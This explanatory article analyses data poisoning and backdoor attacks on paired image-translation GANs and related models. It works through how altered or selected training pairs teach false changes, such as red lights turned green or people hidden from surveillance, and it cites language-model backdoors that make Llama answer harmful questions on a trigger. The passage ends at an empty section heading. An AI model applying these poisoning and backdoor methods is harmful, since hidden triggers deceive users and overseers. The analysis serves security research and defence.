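# Data poisoning of paired image-to-image GANs and why people miss its effects

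## Paired image translation and who can alter its training data

Paired image translation is a way of training a model to turn one kind of image into another, using examples that match each input (the source image) with the desired output (the target image). A pair might be a street map and an aerial photograph of the same streets, or a photograph taken through a rain-spattered lens and a clear photograph of the same view. The model has no guide to correct output other than these pairs, so a person who alters them can teach it a false change. For example, a rain-removal model may turn a red traffic light green while removing the raindrops. Security researchers call this kind of tampering data poisoning. Few of them have studied it on paired models, so much of what follows relies on research into related kinds of image generator.

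### How pix2pix learns from pairs

The best-known method is pix2pix. Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, presented it as a single recipe for many tasks, among them colouring black-and-white photographs and turning daytime scenes into night. It is a conditional GAN (generative adversarial network), which consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator takes a source image and produces an output. The discriminator receives the source image together with either the true target or the generator's output, and estimates whether the two form a real pair. The full objective has two parts:

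$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}=\mathbb{E}\big[\log D(x,y)+\log\big(1-D(x,\hat{y})\big)\big]$$

$$G^*=\arg\min_G\max_D\ \big(\mathcal{L}_{adv}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\lVert y-\hat{y}\rVert_1\big)$$

Here *x* is a source image, *y* is its target, and *z* is random noise that lets the output vary. *G(x,z)*, or *ŷ* for short, is the generator's output. *D* is the discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, that a pair is real, and 𝔼 is an average over the training pairs and the noise. The top line is the adversarial loss. It rises when the discriminator gives real pairs high scores and the generator's pairs low ones, so training alternates between adjusting *D* to increase it and adjusting *G* to decrease it. The term between double bars is the L1 loss, the average absolute difference between the pixels of the output and those of the target. Its weight is λ, which Isola and colleagues set to 100, and *G\** is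 the generator that results from training.

L1 loss gets the broad layout and colours right but blurs the detail, because a blurred average gives the lowest expected error when several sharp images are possible. The discriminator, which examines patches of 70 by 70 pixels, penalises that blur. Isola and colleagues measured the effect by generating street photographs from maps of labelled regions and then using a separate recognition network to label the photographs. The network labelled 42% of pixels correctly when the generator had trained on L1 loss alone, 66% when it had trained on L1 loss and the discriminator's loss together, and 80% on real photographs. When they removed L1 loss and used a discriminator that did not receive the source image, accuracy fell to 22% and the generator produced almost the same picture for every input.

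Both losses therefore tie the output to its own source and use *y* as the standard of correctness, with no independent record of the scene. Training sets can also be small. Isola and colleagues got decent results on building façades from 400 images. Altering four pairs in a set of 400 gives a poisoning rate (the share of training pairs that someone has altered) of 1%.

Many tasks offer no pairs, since nobody can photograph a horse and the same horse as a zebra. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN for these tasks, which learns from two unmatched collections of images. An adversarial loss alone would let it map any horse to any zebra, so CycleGAN also trains a second generator in the opposite direction and penalises any difference between the original image and its round-trip translation. The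 particular weak point of paired training is that an attacker can falsify the stated match between an input and an output. CycleGAN's training data contains no such matches, though an attacker can still tamper with either collection.

### Scoring an output with PSNR and SSIM

Researchers usually score a translation by comparing the output with a target that they kept out of training. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) begins with the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared pixel differences, and converts it to decibels:

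$$\text{PSNR}=10\cdot\log_{10}\left(\frac{\text{MAX}^2}{\text{MSE}}\right)$$

MAX is the highest value a pixel can take, which is 255 in an 8-bit image. Higher scores mean a closer match. Because the error is averaged over the whole image, small objects have little effect on the score. If a grey image of 256 by 256 pixels matches its target exactly except for a traffic light of 200 pixels, each wrong by 100 grey levels, its PSNR is still about 33 decibels. That would pass for a very good translation in most of the studies below.

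The structural similarity index (SSIM) uses the means, standard deviations and covariance of two images' pixel values to compare their brightness, contrast and structure, then multiplies the three results. Identical images score 1. SSIM handles small distortions better than PSNR and agrees more closely with human perception, according to *H&E to IHC virtual staining methods in breast cancer*, a 2025 review of software that imitates the chemical stains pathologists use on tissue.

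High PSNR and SSIM scores don't guarantee that the output is right about what matters. The review describes a staining model, pyramid Pix2Pix, that scored higher on both than other pix2pix models. When two pathologists examined its images, fewer than 40% showed the same level of the cancer marker HER2 as the real stain. A plausible output looks like a real image of its kind, and a faithful output also shows what was in the scene. PSNR and SSIM measure closeness to the target, so they indicate faithfulness only to the extent that the target is correct. If the test pairs are also poisoned, both scores rise when the model makes the false change.

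### Where paired GANs remain in use

Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise over many steps, have set the standard for image generation in general. Paired GANs remain most competitive in medical imaging, where hospitals can collect matched images and speed is useful. *Benchmarking GANs, Diffusion Models, and Flow Matching for T1w-to-T2w MRI Translation* (Moschetto, Puglisi and colleagues, 2025) compared several types of model, built on the same underlying network and trained to turn one type of brain scan into another. Pix2pix reached an SSIM of 0.862, against 0.469 for the better of two diffusion models. It produced an image in 0.05 seconds, while that diffusion model took 41 seconds.

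The best model varies by task. *Comparative Analysis of GAN and Diffusion for MRI-to-CT translation* (2025) cites an earlier comparison, on making CT images from MRI, in which a diffusion model scored highest and the GAN tended to produce severe artefacts. Simpler models can also do well. In *Do We Really Need Diffusion?*, Pirwass, Glimm and colleagues (2026) estimated the fat content of tissue from routine MRI with a plain U-Net, the type of network that pix2pix uses as its generator. They trained it on L1 loss with no discriminator, and it was more accurate than a diffusion model and 208 times faster. A model trained without a discriminator would still be exposed to bad pairs, because L1 loss compares the output directly with the target.

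Paired GANs still appear in new work. *Synthetic MRI from radiotherapy planning CT images for Head‐and‐Neck Cancer* (Ramachandran, Dhargave and colleagues, October 2026) used one to derive MRI-like images from CT scans used to plan radiotherapy. The skin-cancer study *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Virtual Histopathology* trained pix2pix on images of the same slides before and after chemical staining. Of the 28 breast-cancer staining models in the 2025 review, only two use diffusion.

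### What counts as data poisoning

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data "by either inserting or modifying training samples". For paired models, it works better to define poisoning slightly more broadly, as changing a training set to change what the trained model does. This definition also covers someone who alters no images but chooses which genuine pairs to include.

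A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. NIST describes backdoors mainly in classifiers, where the trigger causes a wrong label, but in a model that produces images it causes a wrong picture. *BAAAN* (Salem, Sautter and colleagues, 2020) trained image-reconstruction models that copied ordinary pictures normally but returned an inverted picture when the input contained a small coloured square. Poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor, but much poisoning involves no trigger.

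In *Poisoning Attack on Deep Generative Models in Autonomous Driving*, Ding, Tian and colleagues produced the rain-removal model in 2019 by pasting a red light into rainy source images and a green light at the same place in the clear targets. This is data poisoning under either definition. The basic version has no backdoor, because the model learns to change red lights in general. They also made a version that is meant to change the light only when a cartoon pattern, the trigger, is in view.

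If a car's rain-removal software shows a green light where the real one is red, data poisoning is only one possible cause.

The training pairs may be unaltered, and someone may instead have disturbed the camera image when the model was used, which NIST calls evasion. The model is unchanged, and the fault disappears when the disturbance is removed. Backdoor attacks partly resemble evasion because the attacker normally has to put a trigger into the input as well as alter the training data. However, the attacker doesn't always have to add the trigger. Ding and colleagues suggest a particular street-name sign as a possible trigger, and such a sign is already at the junction.

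The car company may instead have downloaded a finished model from a malicious supplier. Ding and colleagues treat this as indirect access to the training data, and it is fair to say the supplier poisoned a dataset. NIST, however, classifies attacks in which the adversary controls the model as model poisoning. The difference matters to the company in practice because it has only a trained network and no pairs to inspect. Unlike someone who can only alter pairs, the supplier could also have rewritten the training procedure, as Salem and colleagues assume in their attacks.

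The same fault could arise by accident. If someone photographs a junction through a wet lens and then through a clean one, the traffic light may change between shots, and the resulting pair would affect the model in the same way as a poisoned one. Staining datasets have a milder version of this problem, since the two images often come from neighbouring slices of tissue whose cells do not line up. NIST excludes flaws that arise outside adversarial use from its scope. But that distinction depends on intent, which cannot be seen in the pixels, so anyone who checks a dataset has to look for both accidental and deliberate flaws.

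The last possibility is close to the reverse of poisoning a GAN, though the two sound alike. *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019) describes a GAN that generates training examples to degrade a classifier. Used against the car, it would generate misleading training images for the system that recognises traffic lights. The rain-removal model may be working perfectly, because the attack targets the classifier.

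### Who could alter the pairs

An attacker does not always need to alter both images in a pair. Ding and colleagues altered both, which works with almost any street scene because the attacker adds the traffic light. An attacker who can change only the targets could find pairs that already show a red light and repaint it green in the target. One who can change only the sources could find pairs with a green light and repaint it red. This also trains the model to turn red lights green, and every target remains a genuine photograph. These one-sided attacks follow from how the losses work, but the driving experiments did not test them.

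Selecting which genuine pairs to include in the training data gives an attacker less control than altering them. No genuine pair shows a red light turning green, so selection cannot teach a model that change, but it can make a feature too rare or too common. *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) varied only the share of tumour scans in training, and the errors of a paired conditional GAN shifted with it.

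Insiders have the widest access. Ding and colleagues point to a malicious employee, or a spy from a competitor, who adds or replaces data while a company is still collecting it. Such a person could change sources, targets and selection, and may know what checks the data will face. In practice, their access depends on their job, and a technician who only aligns or cleans the target images may never touch a source. An intruder who breaks into the training system or its rented cloud could do whatever the stolen account permits, but the company may still have an earlier copy of the data for comparison.

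No such copy exists when the poison is there from the start, which makes the publisher of a public dataset a difficult case. The publisher chooses the source and target images and which pairs to include, but not how later users will crop, filter or mix them. NIST warns that an adversary with modest funds could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use for training. In the 2025 review, 19 of the 28 staining models used one or both of two public paired collections, BCI and MIST. Nothing suggests that anyone has tampered with either, but a few bad pairs in such a widely used collection would pass into many models.

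In federated learning, several institutions train one model together while each keeps its own images, and a central server combines the results. A participating hospital could alter only its own data, but the server could not inspect the raw images for tampering. Jin and Li (2022), in *Backdoor Attack is A Devil in Federated GAN-based Medical Image Synthesis*, showed that one participant could corrupt the shared model with a trigger covering less than 0.5% of the image. Their GAN generated medical images from noise and did not use pairs. A later version of the work, *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis* (2022), explains that the poison could enter only through the participant's local discriminator. In a paired model, a hospital would presumably control both images in each of its pairs, and a false target could also affect the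 generator through the L1 loss. The hospital could also choose which of its patients to include. Its influence would depend on how much weight the server gave its contribution.

An attacker could take any of these routes, but NIST considers poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because it requires some control over training. The incidents NIST lists involve a chatbot, email spam filters and a malware-scanning service, and none involves image translation.

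## How altered pairs teach the model a false change

Altering some of the pairs gives the model conflicting examples. A red traffic light stays red in the clean pairs and turns green in the poisoned ones. Poisoning only 6% of the pairs may be enough to teach the model this change, because most clean pairs show no traffic light and so don't affect what the model does with one. Only clean pairs with a red light counteract the poisoned ones, and there may be very few of those.

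### How each loss settles the conflict

*Noise2Noise* (Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues, 2018) explains the principle with unreliable readings of a room's temperature. The task is to choose the number with the smallest average error relative to the readings. That number is the mean if the error is the squared difference, and the median if it is the absolute difference, as in L1 loss. A network trained on image pairs can in theory solve the same problem separately for each input.

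Take one pixel in the middle of the traffic light. Let *a* be its value in the clean targets, *b* its value in the poisoned targets, and *p* the share of red-light examples that are poisoned. If the model outputs the value *v* for a red light, its average loss at that pixel is

$$\text{L1 loss: }\ (1-p)\,|v-a|+p\,|v-b|$$

$$\text{Squared loss: }\ (1-p)\,(v-a)^2+p\,(v-b)^2$$

Under L1 loss, moving *v* one level from *a* towards *b* adds 1 − *p* to the average loss and subtracts *p* from it. If *p* is above one half, every such step lowers the loss, so the best value is *b*, the majority colour. If *p* is below one half, *a* is the majority colour and the best value. Under squared loss, the best value is a blend, (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*, which moves gradually from *a* to *b* as *p* grows.

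Suppose an attacker has turned a red light green in 60 of a training set's 1,000 pairs, a poisoning rate of 6%. The colour that L1 loss favours depends on how many clean pairs contain a red light. If only 10 do, 60 of the 70 relevant examples (86%) are false, and the loss favours green. If 100 do, 60 of the 160 relevant examples (37.5%) are false, and the loss favours red.

Squared loss gives a mixture in both cases. If the pixel's green channel is 40 for a red light and 200 for a green one, squared loss would set it to 177 in the first case and 100 in the second, where the light would be a muddy colour.

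An attacker can raise the share of false lights without altering more pairs. Pasting five lights into each of the 60 images gives 300 false lights. If 100 clean images have one light each, 75% of all the lights are false, and L1 loss would favour green again.

Trained networks behave roughly as the calculation predicts. Lehtinen and colleagues trained a network to remove text scattered over photographs, using sources and targets that all had text on them. With squared loss, the output shifted towards the average colour of the text. L1 loss recovered the picture, because each pixel kept its original colour more often than not. In another test, they replaced pixels with random colours. L1 loss gave good results while fewer than half the pixels were random, but above that it quickly pulled dark and bright areas towards grey.

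Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Noise2Noise Revisited*, found a similar difference at a much lower dose. They turned 5% of the pixels in the training targets black or white. On moderately noisy images, PSNR fell by 1.04 decibels for the model trained with squared loss and by 0.07 for the one trained with L1 loss. They attribute this to how much influence a pixel has on training, which grows with the pixel's error under squared loss, so that a few very wrong pixels can dominate, but has a fixed limit under L1 loss.

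The corruption in both studies was random, so these results don't show that L1 loss protects a model from poisoning. In poisoned pairs, a red traffic light in the source image is always the same wrong colour, green, in the target. Once most red lights are paired with green ones, L1 loss should lead the model to output a fully green light.

This simplified calculation covers one pixel with only two possible colours, gives every example equal weight and assumes that training finds the best possible answer. It also leaves out the random noise that pix2pix can use to vary its output, but this matters little because Isola and colleagues found that the output hardly varied.

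The riskiest assumption is that the network treats all red lights alike. A light that an attacker has pasted in may have hard edges or no raindrops over it. If the network can tell pasted lights from photographed ones, it can reduce its loss by changing only the pasted ones. The attack would then fail on the road even with a false share of 86%.

### What the discriminator adds

The discriminator does not decide by majority. It trains on the poisoned pairs as examples of real ones, so it learns that a red light in the source can go with a green light in the target. Among pairs whose source shows a red light, let *r* be the share of real pairs with a given output colour and *g* the share of the generator's pairs with that colour. The adversarial loss in pix2pix is highest when the discriminator gives that colour the score

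$$D=\frac{r}{r+g}$$

If 37.5% of the examples are false and the generator always leaves the light red, red scores 0.625/1.625, or 0.38. A green light would score close to 1, because it appears in real pairs and the generator never makes one. The adversarial loss therefore pushes somewhat towards green even where L1 loss favours red. A muddy colour scores close to 0 because no real pair contains it.

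Isola and colleagues point out that an adversarial loss can in principle make the colours of the outputs match the true distribution. After poisoning, that distribution includes the false green. A generator whose output hardly varies cannot turn 37.5% of red lights green at random, so it has to produce one colour for any given image. The calculation doesn't determine which colour that would be when the two losses favour different ones.

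### Why a small share of a large dataset can be enough

The same reasoning applies to models that learn from captions instead of source images. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding et al., 2023) examined 600 million captioned images used to train text-to-image diffusion models. It found that more than 92% of the concepts each appeared in less than 0.04% of the captions, a property it called concept sparsity. To corrupt one concept, an attacker therefore has to offset only the clean images of that concept and closely related ones. The simplest attack in the paper paired captions about dogs with pictures of cats, and 500 to 1,000 such pairs were enough to corrupt the model's images of dogs. With carefully optimised images, fewer than 100 pairs were enough.

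More recent work on language models shows that a tiny share of poison can be enough when almost no clean examples compete with it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of several sizes from scratch on text that included documents in which a trigger phrase came just before gibberish. At every size, 250 such documents made the model produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest model had trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. For the largest model, the poison was only 0.00016% of the training text.

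A likely reason is that ordinary text rarely contains the trigger, so adding more of it does not contradict the poison. Extra clean photographs would dilute an untriggered attack on red lights only to the extent that they showed red lights.

Souly and colleagues also found that 100 documents were not enough. The median calculation doesn't account for this, because in it a single false example is already a majority if nothing contradicts it. In practice, a network has to train on the false example some minimum number of times before it learns the change. That number presumably differs between a language model and an image translator, so neither the 250 documents nor the 100 dog pictures can be used to estimate it for pix2pix.

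### How Ding and colleagues altered the pairs

In their 2019 attack on traffic lights, Ding and colleagues chose pairs at random and picked a random position for each one. They pasted a red light at that position in the source and a green light at the same position in the target. In a second attack, they pasted a 30 km/h speed-limit sign into the source and an 80 km/h sign into the target.

The red and green lights have to be in the same position because the model learns by comparing its output with the target pixel by pixel. If the green light were somewhere else, the source would contain no cue for where it belonged. Moving both lights together from one pair to the next makes the red light the only reliable cue for the green one.

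The rain-removal model was an existing design. For *Attentive Generative Adversarial Network for Raindrop Removal from A Single Image*, Qian, Tan and colleagues (2017) photographed each scene twice, once through a pane of glass sprayed with water and once through an identical clean pane, and collected 1,119 pairs. They trained a generator and a discriminator together, as in pix2pix, but with two relevant differences.

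This model uses squared errors instead of L1 loss. Some compare pixels, and others compare features that a separate recognition network extracts from the images. The median rule therefore doesn't apply, and a mixture of clean and poisoned examples should produce a blend of red and green. The adversarial loss has a weight of only 0.01.

The discriminator also receives the output without the source, so it cannot detect that a traffic light has changed from red to green. It judges whether the picture looks like a real, clear photograph, and a green light passes whatever colour it was behind the raindrops. In pix2pix, the discriminator does receive the source, so poisoning has to teach it that red may turn green.

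The rain-removal model may have a further weakness, which Ding and colleagues do not discuss. Qian and colleagues locate the raindrops in a training pair by subtracting one image from the other and marking every pixel that differs by more than a set amount. They use the resulting masks to train the part of the generator that directs it to areas that need repair. A light that is red in the source and green in the target would also be marked. If Ding and colleagues made the masks from the altered pairs, the model would have learned to treat red lights as raindrops.

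Their other image model, RCAN, performs super-resolution, turning a small or blurred image into a larger, sharp one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Image Super-Resolution Using Very Deep Residual Channel Attention Networks*, trained it on 800 images with L1 loss and no discriminator. The attack changed this model's output too, so it can work without a discriminator. But neither model combines L1 loss with a discriminator that takes both images as input, as pix2pix does. Ding and colleagues also did not train the rain-removal model without its discriminator, so their results don't show how much the discriminator helps or hinders the attack.

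The researchers chose the number of altered pairs by trial and error. They trained the model on a poisoned dataset and scored the false change. If the score passed a threshold, they reduced the number of altered pairs; otherwise, they increased it. They repeated this until the gap between the numbers that worked and the numbers that failed was small. The poisoning rates they arrived at met this threshold, but their paper does not state its value.

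The search also requires an attacker who has the full dataset and can train the victim's model repeatedly. An outsider who slips a few altered pairs into a public collection would have to guess how much poisoned data to use.

The rain-removal attacks altered 6.25% of the pairs, which is at most 70 pairs if they used the whole dataset. The super-resolution attacks altered 20%, or about 160 of 800.

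Ding and colleagues also tested an English-to-German translation model. Altering about 0.03% of the sentence pairs made it translate "Falling rock" as a speed limit of 100 kilometres per hour. Such a small share would make sense if the phrase hardly ever appeared in the clean sentences, but they do not report how often it did.

### How far the outputs changed

For testing, Ding and colleagues used traffic lights and signs recorded by vehicle cameras, from datasets separate from the training images. This checks whether a change learned from pasted objects carries over to real ones. The table gives their results for the two image models.

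| Model and false change | Objects per altered image | Poisoning rate | Share of all pixels altered | Change towards false object (SSIM / PSNR) | Loss of normal quality (SSIM / PSNR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain removal, light | 5 | 6.25% | 0.103% | 65.60% / 53.05% | 0.13% / 0.66% |
| Rain removal, sign | 3 | 6.25% | 0.173% | 9.47% / 27.92% | 0.01% / 0.73% |
| Rain removal, light with trigger | 2 | 6.25% | 0.441% | 61.46% / 44.16% | 0.35% / 1.56% |
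| Super-resolution, light | 1 | 20% | 0.008% | 63.82% / 44.07% | 0.02% / 0.13% |
| Super-resolution, sign | 1 | 20% | 0.023% | 7.41% / 17.64% | 0.00% / 0.08% |
| Super-resolution, sign with trigger | 2 | 20% | 0.046% | 5.38% / 17.23% | 0.06% / 0.18% |

(For the last attack, the text of the paper mentions one sign per image and its table lists two. The share of altered pixels is double that of the untriggered attack, which fits two.)

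In the rain-removal attack, five lights take up about 1.6% of an altered image, while in the super-resolution attack, one light takes up about 0.04%. The light's small size may be why super-resolution needed more altered pairs. RCAN trains on random crops 48 pixels wide in the source image, and most crops from an altered picture would miss the light.

It is tempting to read the scores for the false change as success rates, so that the attack worked on about 65% of lights but only 5 to 10% of signs. They measure something else. Ding and colleagues compared the false object with the input and then with the output, and calculated how much closer the output was:

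$$\Delta\text{SSIM}_{bp}=\frac{\text{SSIM}_{bp}-\text{SSIM}_{o}}{\text{SSIM}_{bp}}$$

SSIM*ₒ* is the similarity between the input and the false object, and SSIM*ᵦₚ* is the similarity between the output and the false object. "bp" stands for "by-product", the paper's name for the false change. The formula for PSNR is the same.

The result depends heavily on how similar the two objects were originally. Suppose a red light has an SSIM of 0.30 with a green one, and the model's output has an SSIM of 0.87 with the green one. The formula gives 66%. A 30 sign and an 80 sign share the same ring, background and zero, so their SSIM might be 0.86. If the output reaches 0.95 with the 80 sign, the formula gives only 9%, although this output is closer to the 80 sign than the other was to the green light. A perfect copy of the 80 sign would score only 14%.

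A score of 9% can also come from a failed attack. If the similarity had risen from 0.40 to 0.44, the formula would also give 9%, but the output would look little like an 80 sign. Ding and colleagues give the percentages without the SSIM values behind them, so a reader cannot tell from the score whether the attack worked. Their example pictures show signs that did change, but these may not represent the rest of the results.

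The PSNR figures suggest that the signs changed more than their SSIM scores imply. A relative gain of 28% could mean a rise from 25 to 32 decibels, which would cut the squared error to a fifth. However, the decibel scale is logarithmic, so the same 28% would mean a different reduction in error from a different starting point.

A true attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the model's output passes a stated test of what the attacker wanted. For the traffic light, the test could be whether a detector classifies the output as green. Ding and colleagues did not count outputs this way. They also did not report the number of test images or the spread of the scores, so an average of 65% could describe a model that changes every light fairly well or one that changes some perfectly and others hardly at all.

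The loss of normal quality, which is easier to interpret, is the percentage by which the poisoned model scored below a clean one on the original task. The largest drop in PSNR was 1.56%, and for the untriggered light in rain removal it was 0.66%. Qian and colleagues reported 31.57 decibels for their own model, and a 0.66% drop from that score is about 0.2 decibels. The super-resolution models lost even less. Someone who tested these models only on removing rain or sharpening photographs would have found almost nothing wrong.

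In another version, Ding and colleagues placed objects where viewers seldom look, and this changed the outputs to a similar degree.

### Why a trigger needs counterexamples

In the attacks with a trigger, the model is supposed to change the light or sign only when a cartoon pattern is in view. Pasting a red light and the pattern into some source images, and a green light into their targets, would not be enough on its own to teach this, because the red light alone would predict the green target just as well as the light and the pattern together. Unless the clean pairs happened to contain enough red lights, the model would probably turn all of them green, which an ordinary test drive would expose.

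Ding and colleagues therefore added examples in which the object stays the same. About half of the pasted lights had the pattern and turned green in the target, while the rest lacked it and stayed red. Red lights with the pattern and red lights without it each had a consistent target, so the targets no longer conflicted. Only about 3% of the training pairs taught the false change, since the other 3% taught the model to leave the light red.

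The pattern and the light also have to appear in the same training crop. For the rain-removal attack, Ding and colleagues switched to a version of the dataset with smaller images, so that a crop was more likely to include both.

Souly and colleagues took the same precaution with a language model in 2025. They fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful questions when a trigger was present. For each such example, they added another in which the model refused a harmful question that had no trigger. The fine-tuned model still refused harmful questions without the trigger, and it mostly ignored phrases that only resembled the trigger.

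Ding and colleagues report no equivalent tests. They give a score for the change itself but don't say how often a light stayed red when the pattern was missing or replaced by a similar one, so it is unclear how selective their trigger was.

### Obscuring a chosen object

In a later study, *Hiding Behind Backdoors*, Datta and Shadbolt (2022) attacked a super-resolution model to hide things from a camera. They considered surveillance software that sharpens each image before looking for people. If the sharpening model obscured a person whenever a trigger was in view, the software could not recognise that person.

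Datta and Shadbolt trained EDSR on 800 images to enlarge pictures by a factor of four. Like RCAN, EDSR normally uses L1 loss and no discriminator. They first used a separate network to find the training images that contained a person, a car or a backpack, and to outline the object. In 40% of the images with the chosen object, they put a pattern of random pixels in the top-left corner of the source and covered either the object or the whole scene in the target with noise or blur.

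Without the trigger, L1 loss would favour leaving the object visible, because it is obscured in only 40% of the images and stays visible in the other 60%. With the trigger, every marked image has an obscured target and every unmarked image has a clear one. The unmarked images serve the same purpose as the counterexamples that Ding and colleagues had to add.

Datta and Shadbolt measured the PSNR of the model's output against the obscured target, so a higher figure means the output was closer to what the attacker wanted. The table shows the results for noise.

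| | Person | Car | Backpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered pairs, out of 800 | about 121 (15.15%) | about 20 (2.55%) | about 9 (1.1%) |
| Noise on object, training images | 26.2 dB | 26.6 dB | 25.4 dB |
| Noise on object, new images | 24.3 dB | 8.6 dB | 6.7 dB |
| Noise on whole scene, training images | 28.2 dB | 27.9 dB | 26.7 dB |
| Noise on whole scene, new images | 27.7 dB | 21.9 dB | 19.4 dB |

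The model obscured people, cars and backpacks about equally well in images from the training set. In new images, noise confined to the object worked for people but not for cars or backpacks. With 9 or 20 altered pairs, the model seems to have memorised particular pictures without learning to find a backpack or a car in others.

Datta and Shadbolt attribute the failure to the small number of examples. This is plausible and fits the minimum that Souly and colleagues found in language models. But people, cars and backpacks also differ in size and shape, and Datta and Shadbolt did not vary the number of altered pairs for a single object while obscuring only that object. Covering the whole scene is also an easier task, because the model has to detect the trigger but doesn't have to locate the object.

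Datta and Shadbolt raised the poisoning rate in the whole-scene attack and concluded that a higher rate strengthened the effect. The figures support this for people, whose scores on new images rose from 27.7 to 29.4 and then 30.7 decibels. For cars and backpacks, the score fell at the middle rate before it rose. The setting that controlled the rate also controlled the size and density of the trigger, so even the clear trend for people may not come from the number of altered pairs.

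PSNR is also an awkward measure of concealment. A network can't predict fresh random noise pixel by pixel, so a score near 28 decibels over a whole scene implies that the noise was either mild or the same in every image. Datta and Shadbolt do not specify which. If the noise was mild, a person might still be easy to recognise.

Poisoning degraded the output for ordinary images more than it had in the 2019 experiments. A clean EDSR scored 34.8 decibels on images without a trigger, and the poisoned versions scored between 31.2 and 33.7. The lowest score means that the squared error more than doubled, although Datta and Shadbolt describe the poisoned versions' scores as similar to the clean model's. Someone who knew what score to expect could have noticed the drop.

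Neither Datta and Shadbolt nor Ding and colleagues ran a detector or a driving system on the altered outputs, although both attacks were meant to deceive such a system. They also did not ask people what they noticed in the outputs, repeat the training to see how much the results varied by chance, or poison pix2pix itself. Datta and Shadbolt report how many training images contained each object. Ding and colleagues do not say how many clean pairs contained a red light or a speed-limit sign, so readers cannot calculate the false share in their experiments and test the median rule against it.

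Later studies have extended the method to newer models. Lapid and Dubin (2025), in *Losing Control*, poisoned ControlNet, an add-on that lets a source image such as an edge map guide a text-to-image diffusion model. They paired source images that carried a faint trigger with pornographic or otherwise unsafe targets, and the model produced such pictures when the trigger was present. *BadSR* (2025) returns to super-resolution but assumes a weaker attacker than the 2019 study did. This attacker can alter the dataset but knows nothing about the victim's model, and so has to prepare the poison on a substitute. The attack also explicitly aims to affect whatever software uses the enlarged image.

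## Changing which pairs are included instead of altering images

Every attack described so far put something false into an image, such as a pasted traffic light or a patch of noise. An attacker could instead leave the images unchanged and alter only which pairs the training set contains. Whether this counts as poisoning depends on the method and the attacker's intent, and can't be determined from the effect on the model.

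Suppose a hospital is training a model to turn one type of brain scan into another. An attacker could delete the pairs that show a tumour, or add genuine pairs from healthy people until tumours become rare in the training data. Both are poisoning in the broad sense, although NIST's narrower wording doesn't clearly cover deletion. If a second hospital's data had equally few tumours because it scanned mostly healthy volunteers, its model would have the same fault without any poisoning.

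Someone can therefore poison a training set using only genuine images. The most direct evidence of this effect comes from a study that had no attacker.

### Varying the share of tumours in brain scans

In 2018, Cohen and colleagues wanted to warn doctors about accidental bias in translated scans. They trained models on synthetic brain scans from a public benchmark to turn FLAIR images into T1-weighted ones. These two types of MRI show tissue with different contrast. Half of the 1,700 slices contained a tumour. They kept 300 for testing and built training sets from the other 1,400, raising the share of tumour slices from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

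They trained a CycleGAN, a paired conditional GAN and a paired model with only L1 loss at each of 11 tumour shares, for a total of 33 models. For the paired models, the source and target images always had the same share of tumours. For CycleGAN, half of the source images always had tumours, and only the share in the target images changed.

A separate neural network, used in place of a doctor, classified each translated image as healthy or showing a tumour. It was right for 80% of the test set. Cohen and colleagues also measured the average pixel error against the true T1 image. If the composition of the training set made no difference, both measures would stay level across the 11 models of each kind.

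CycleGAN changed the diagnosis most. It removed tumours from the test images when none of its training targets had tumours, and added tumours to healthy brains when every target had one.

The paired conditional GAN kept the diagnosis steadier, but its pixel error changed with the tumour share. In some examples the classifier labelled every translation correctly, even though the tumour almost disappeared at low shares and grew at high ones. A label of "tumour" or "healthy" does not show changes in tumour size, which may matter a great deal to a patient.

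The model trained with L1 loss was the most consistent. Its error was high only when it was trained without tumours and then had to translate one. When trained only on slices with tumours, it could still translate healthy brains with little trouble, probably because those slices also contained plenty of healthy tissue.

The broad pattern in these differences is more reliable than their exact sizes. The classifier was wrong about one image in five, and with only one model for each combination, we can't tell how much the results would vary by chance.

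### Why the errors differed

CycleGAN's discriminator receives target images without their sources. If none of the real targets contains a tumour, the discriminator can easily identify any output with a tumour as fake, so the generator lowers its loss by removing the tumour. The generator can also learn to add tumours. If 80% of the targets have tumours but only 50% of the sources do, it can match the targets' tumour rate only by adding tumours to at least 60% of the healthy brains. *Semantically Robust Unpaired Image Translation for Data with Unmatched Semantics Statistics* (2020) calls this semantics flipping and treats it as an inherent problem of unpaired GANs whose two collections differ in content.

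CycleGAN can remove a tumour despite the round-trip penalty, which requires it to reconstruct the original tumour from the translated image. The generator can hide the information needed for that reconstruction in the translated image, as a pattern too faint to see. The image then looks healthy, but the second generator can still restore the tumour.

In the conditional GAN, the discriminator also receives the source image. In real pairs, a tumour in the source is always matched by one in the target, so removing it from the output makes the pair look false. In theory, the share of tumour pairs shouldn't matter as long as there are some. Cohen and colleagues suggest that in practice the discriminator has limited capacity and uses more of it on tumours when they are more common. This would explain why tumours changed in size more than they appeared or vanished, but they did not test the explanation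 separately.

Under L1 loss, adding healthy brains to the training set does not change the correct output for a tumour, so even a set with 10% tumour examples gave the model enough to learn from. To make this model miss tumours, an attacker would have to remove nearly all the tumour examples.

The experiment doesn't show how much of CycleGAN's greater error came from its loss, because CycleGAN's source and target images also had different shares of tumours, while the shares always matched for the paired models. A CycleGAN trained on two collections with equal shares might have made fewer changes.

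The paired GAN that Cohen and colleagues trained was not pix2pix, because it had no L1 term. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of GANs in cancer imaging, describes its result as a pix2pix result. Pix2pix relies heavily on L1 loss, so its errors may be closer to those of the L1 model.

### When the source does not settle the answer

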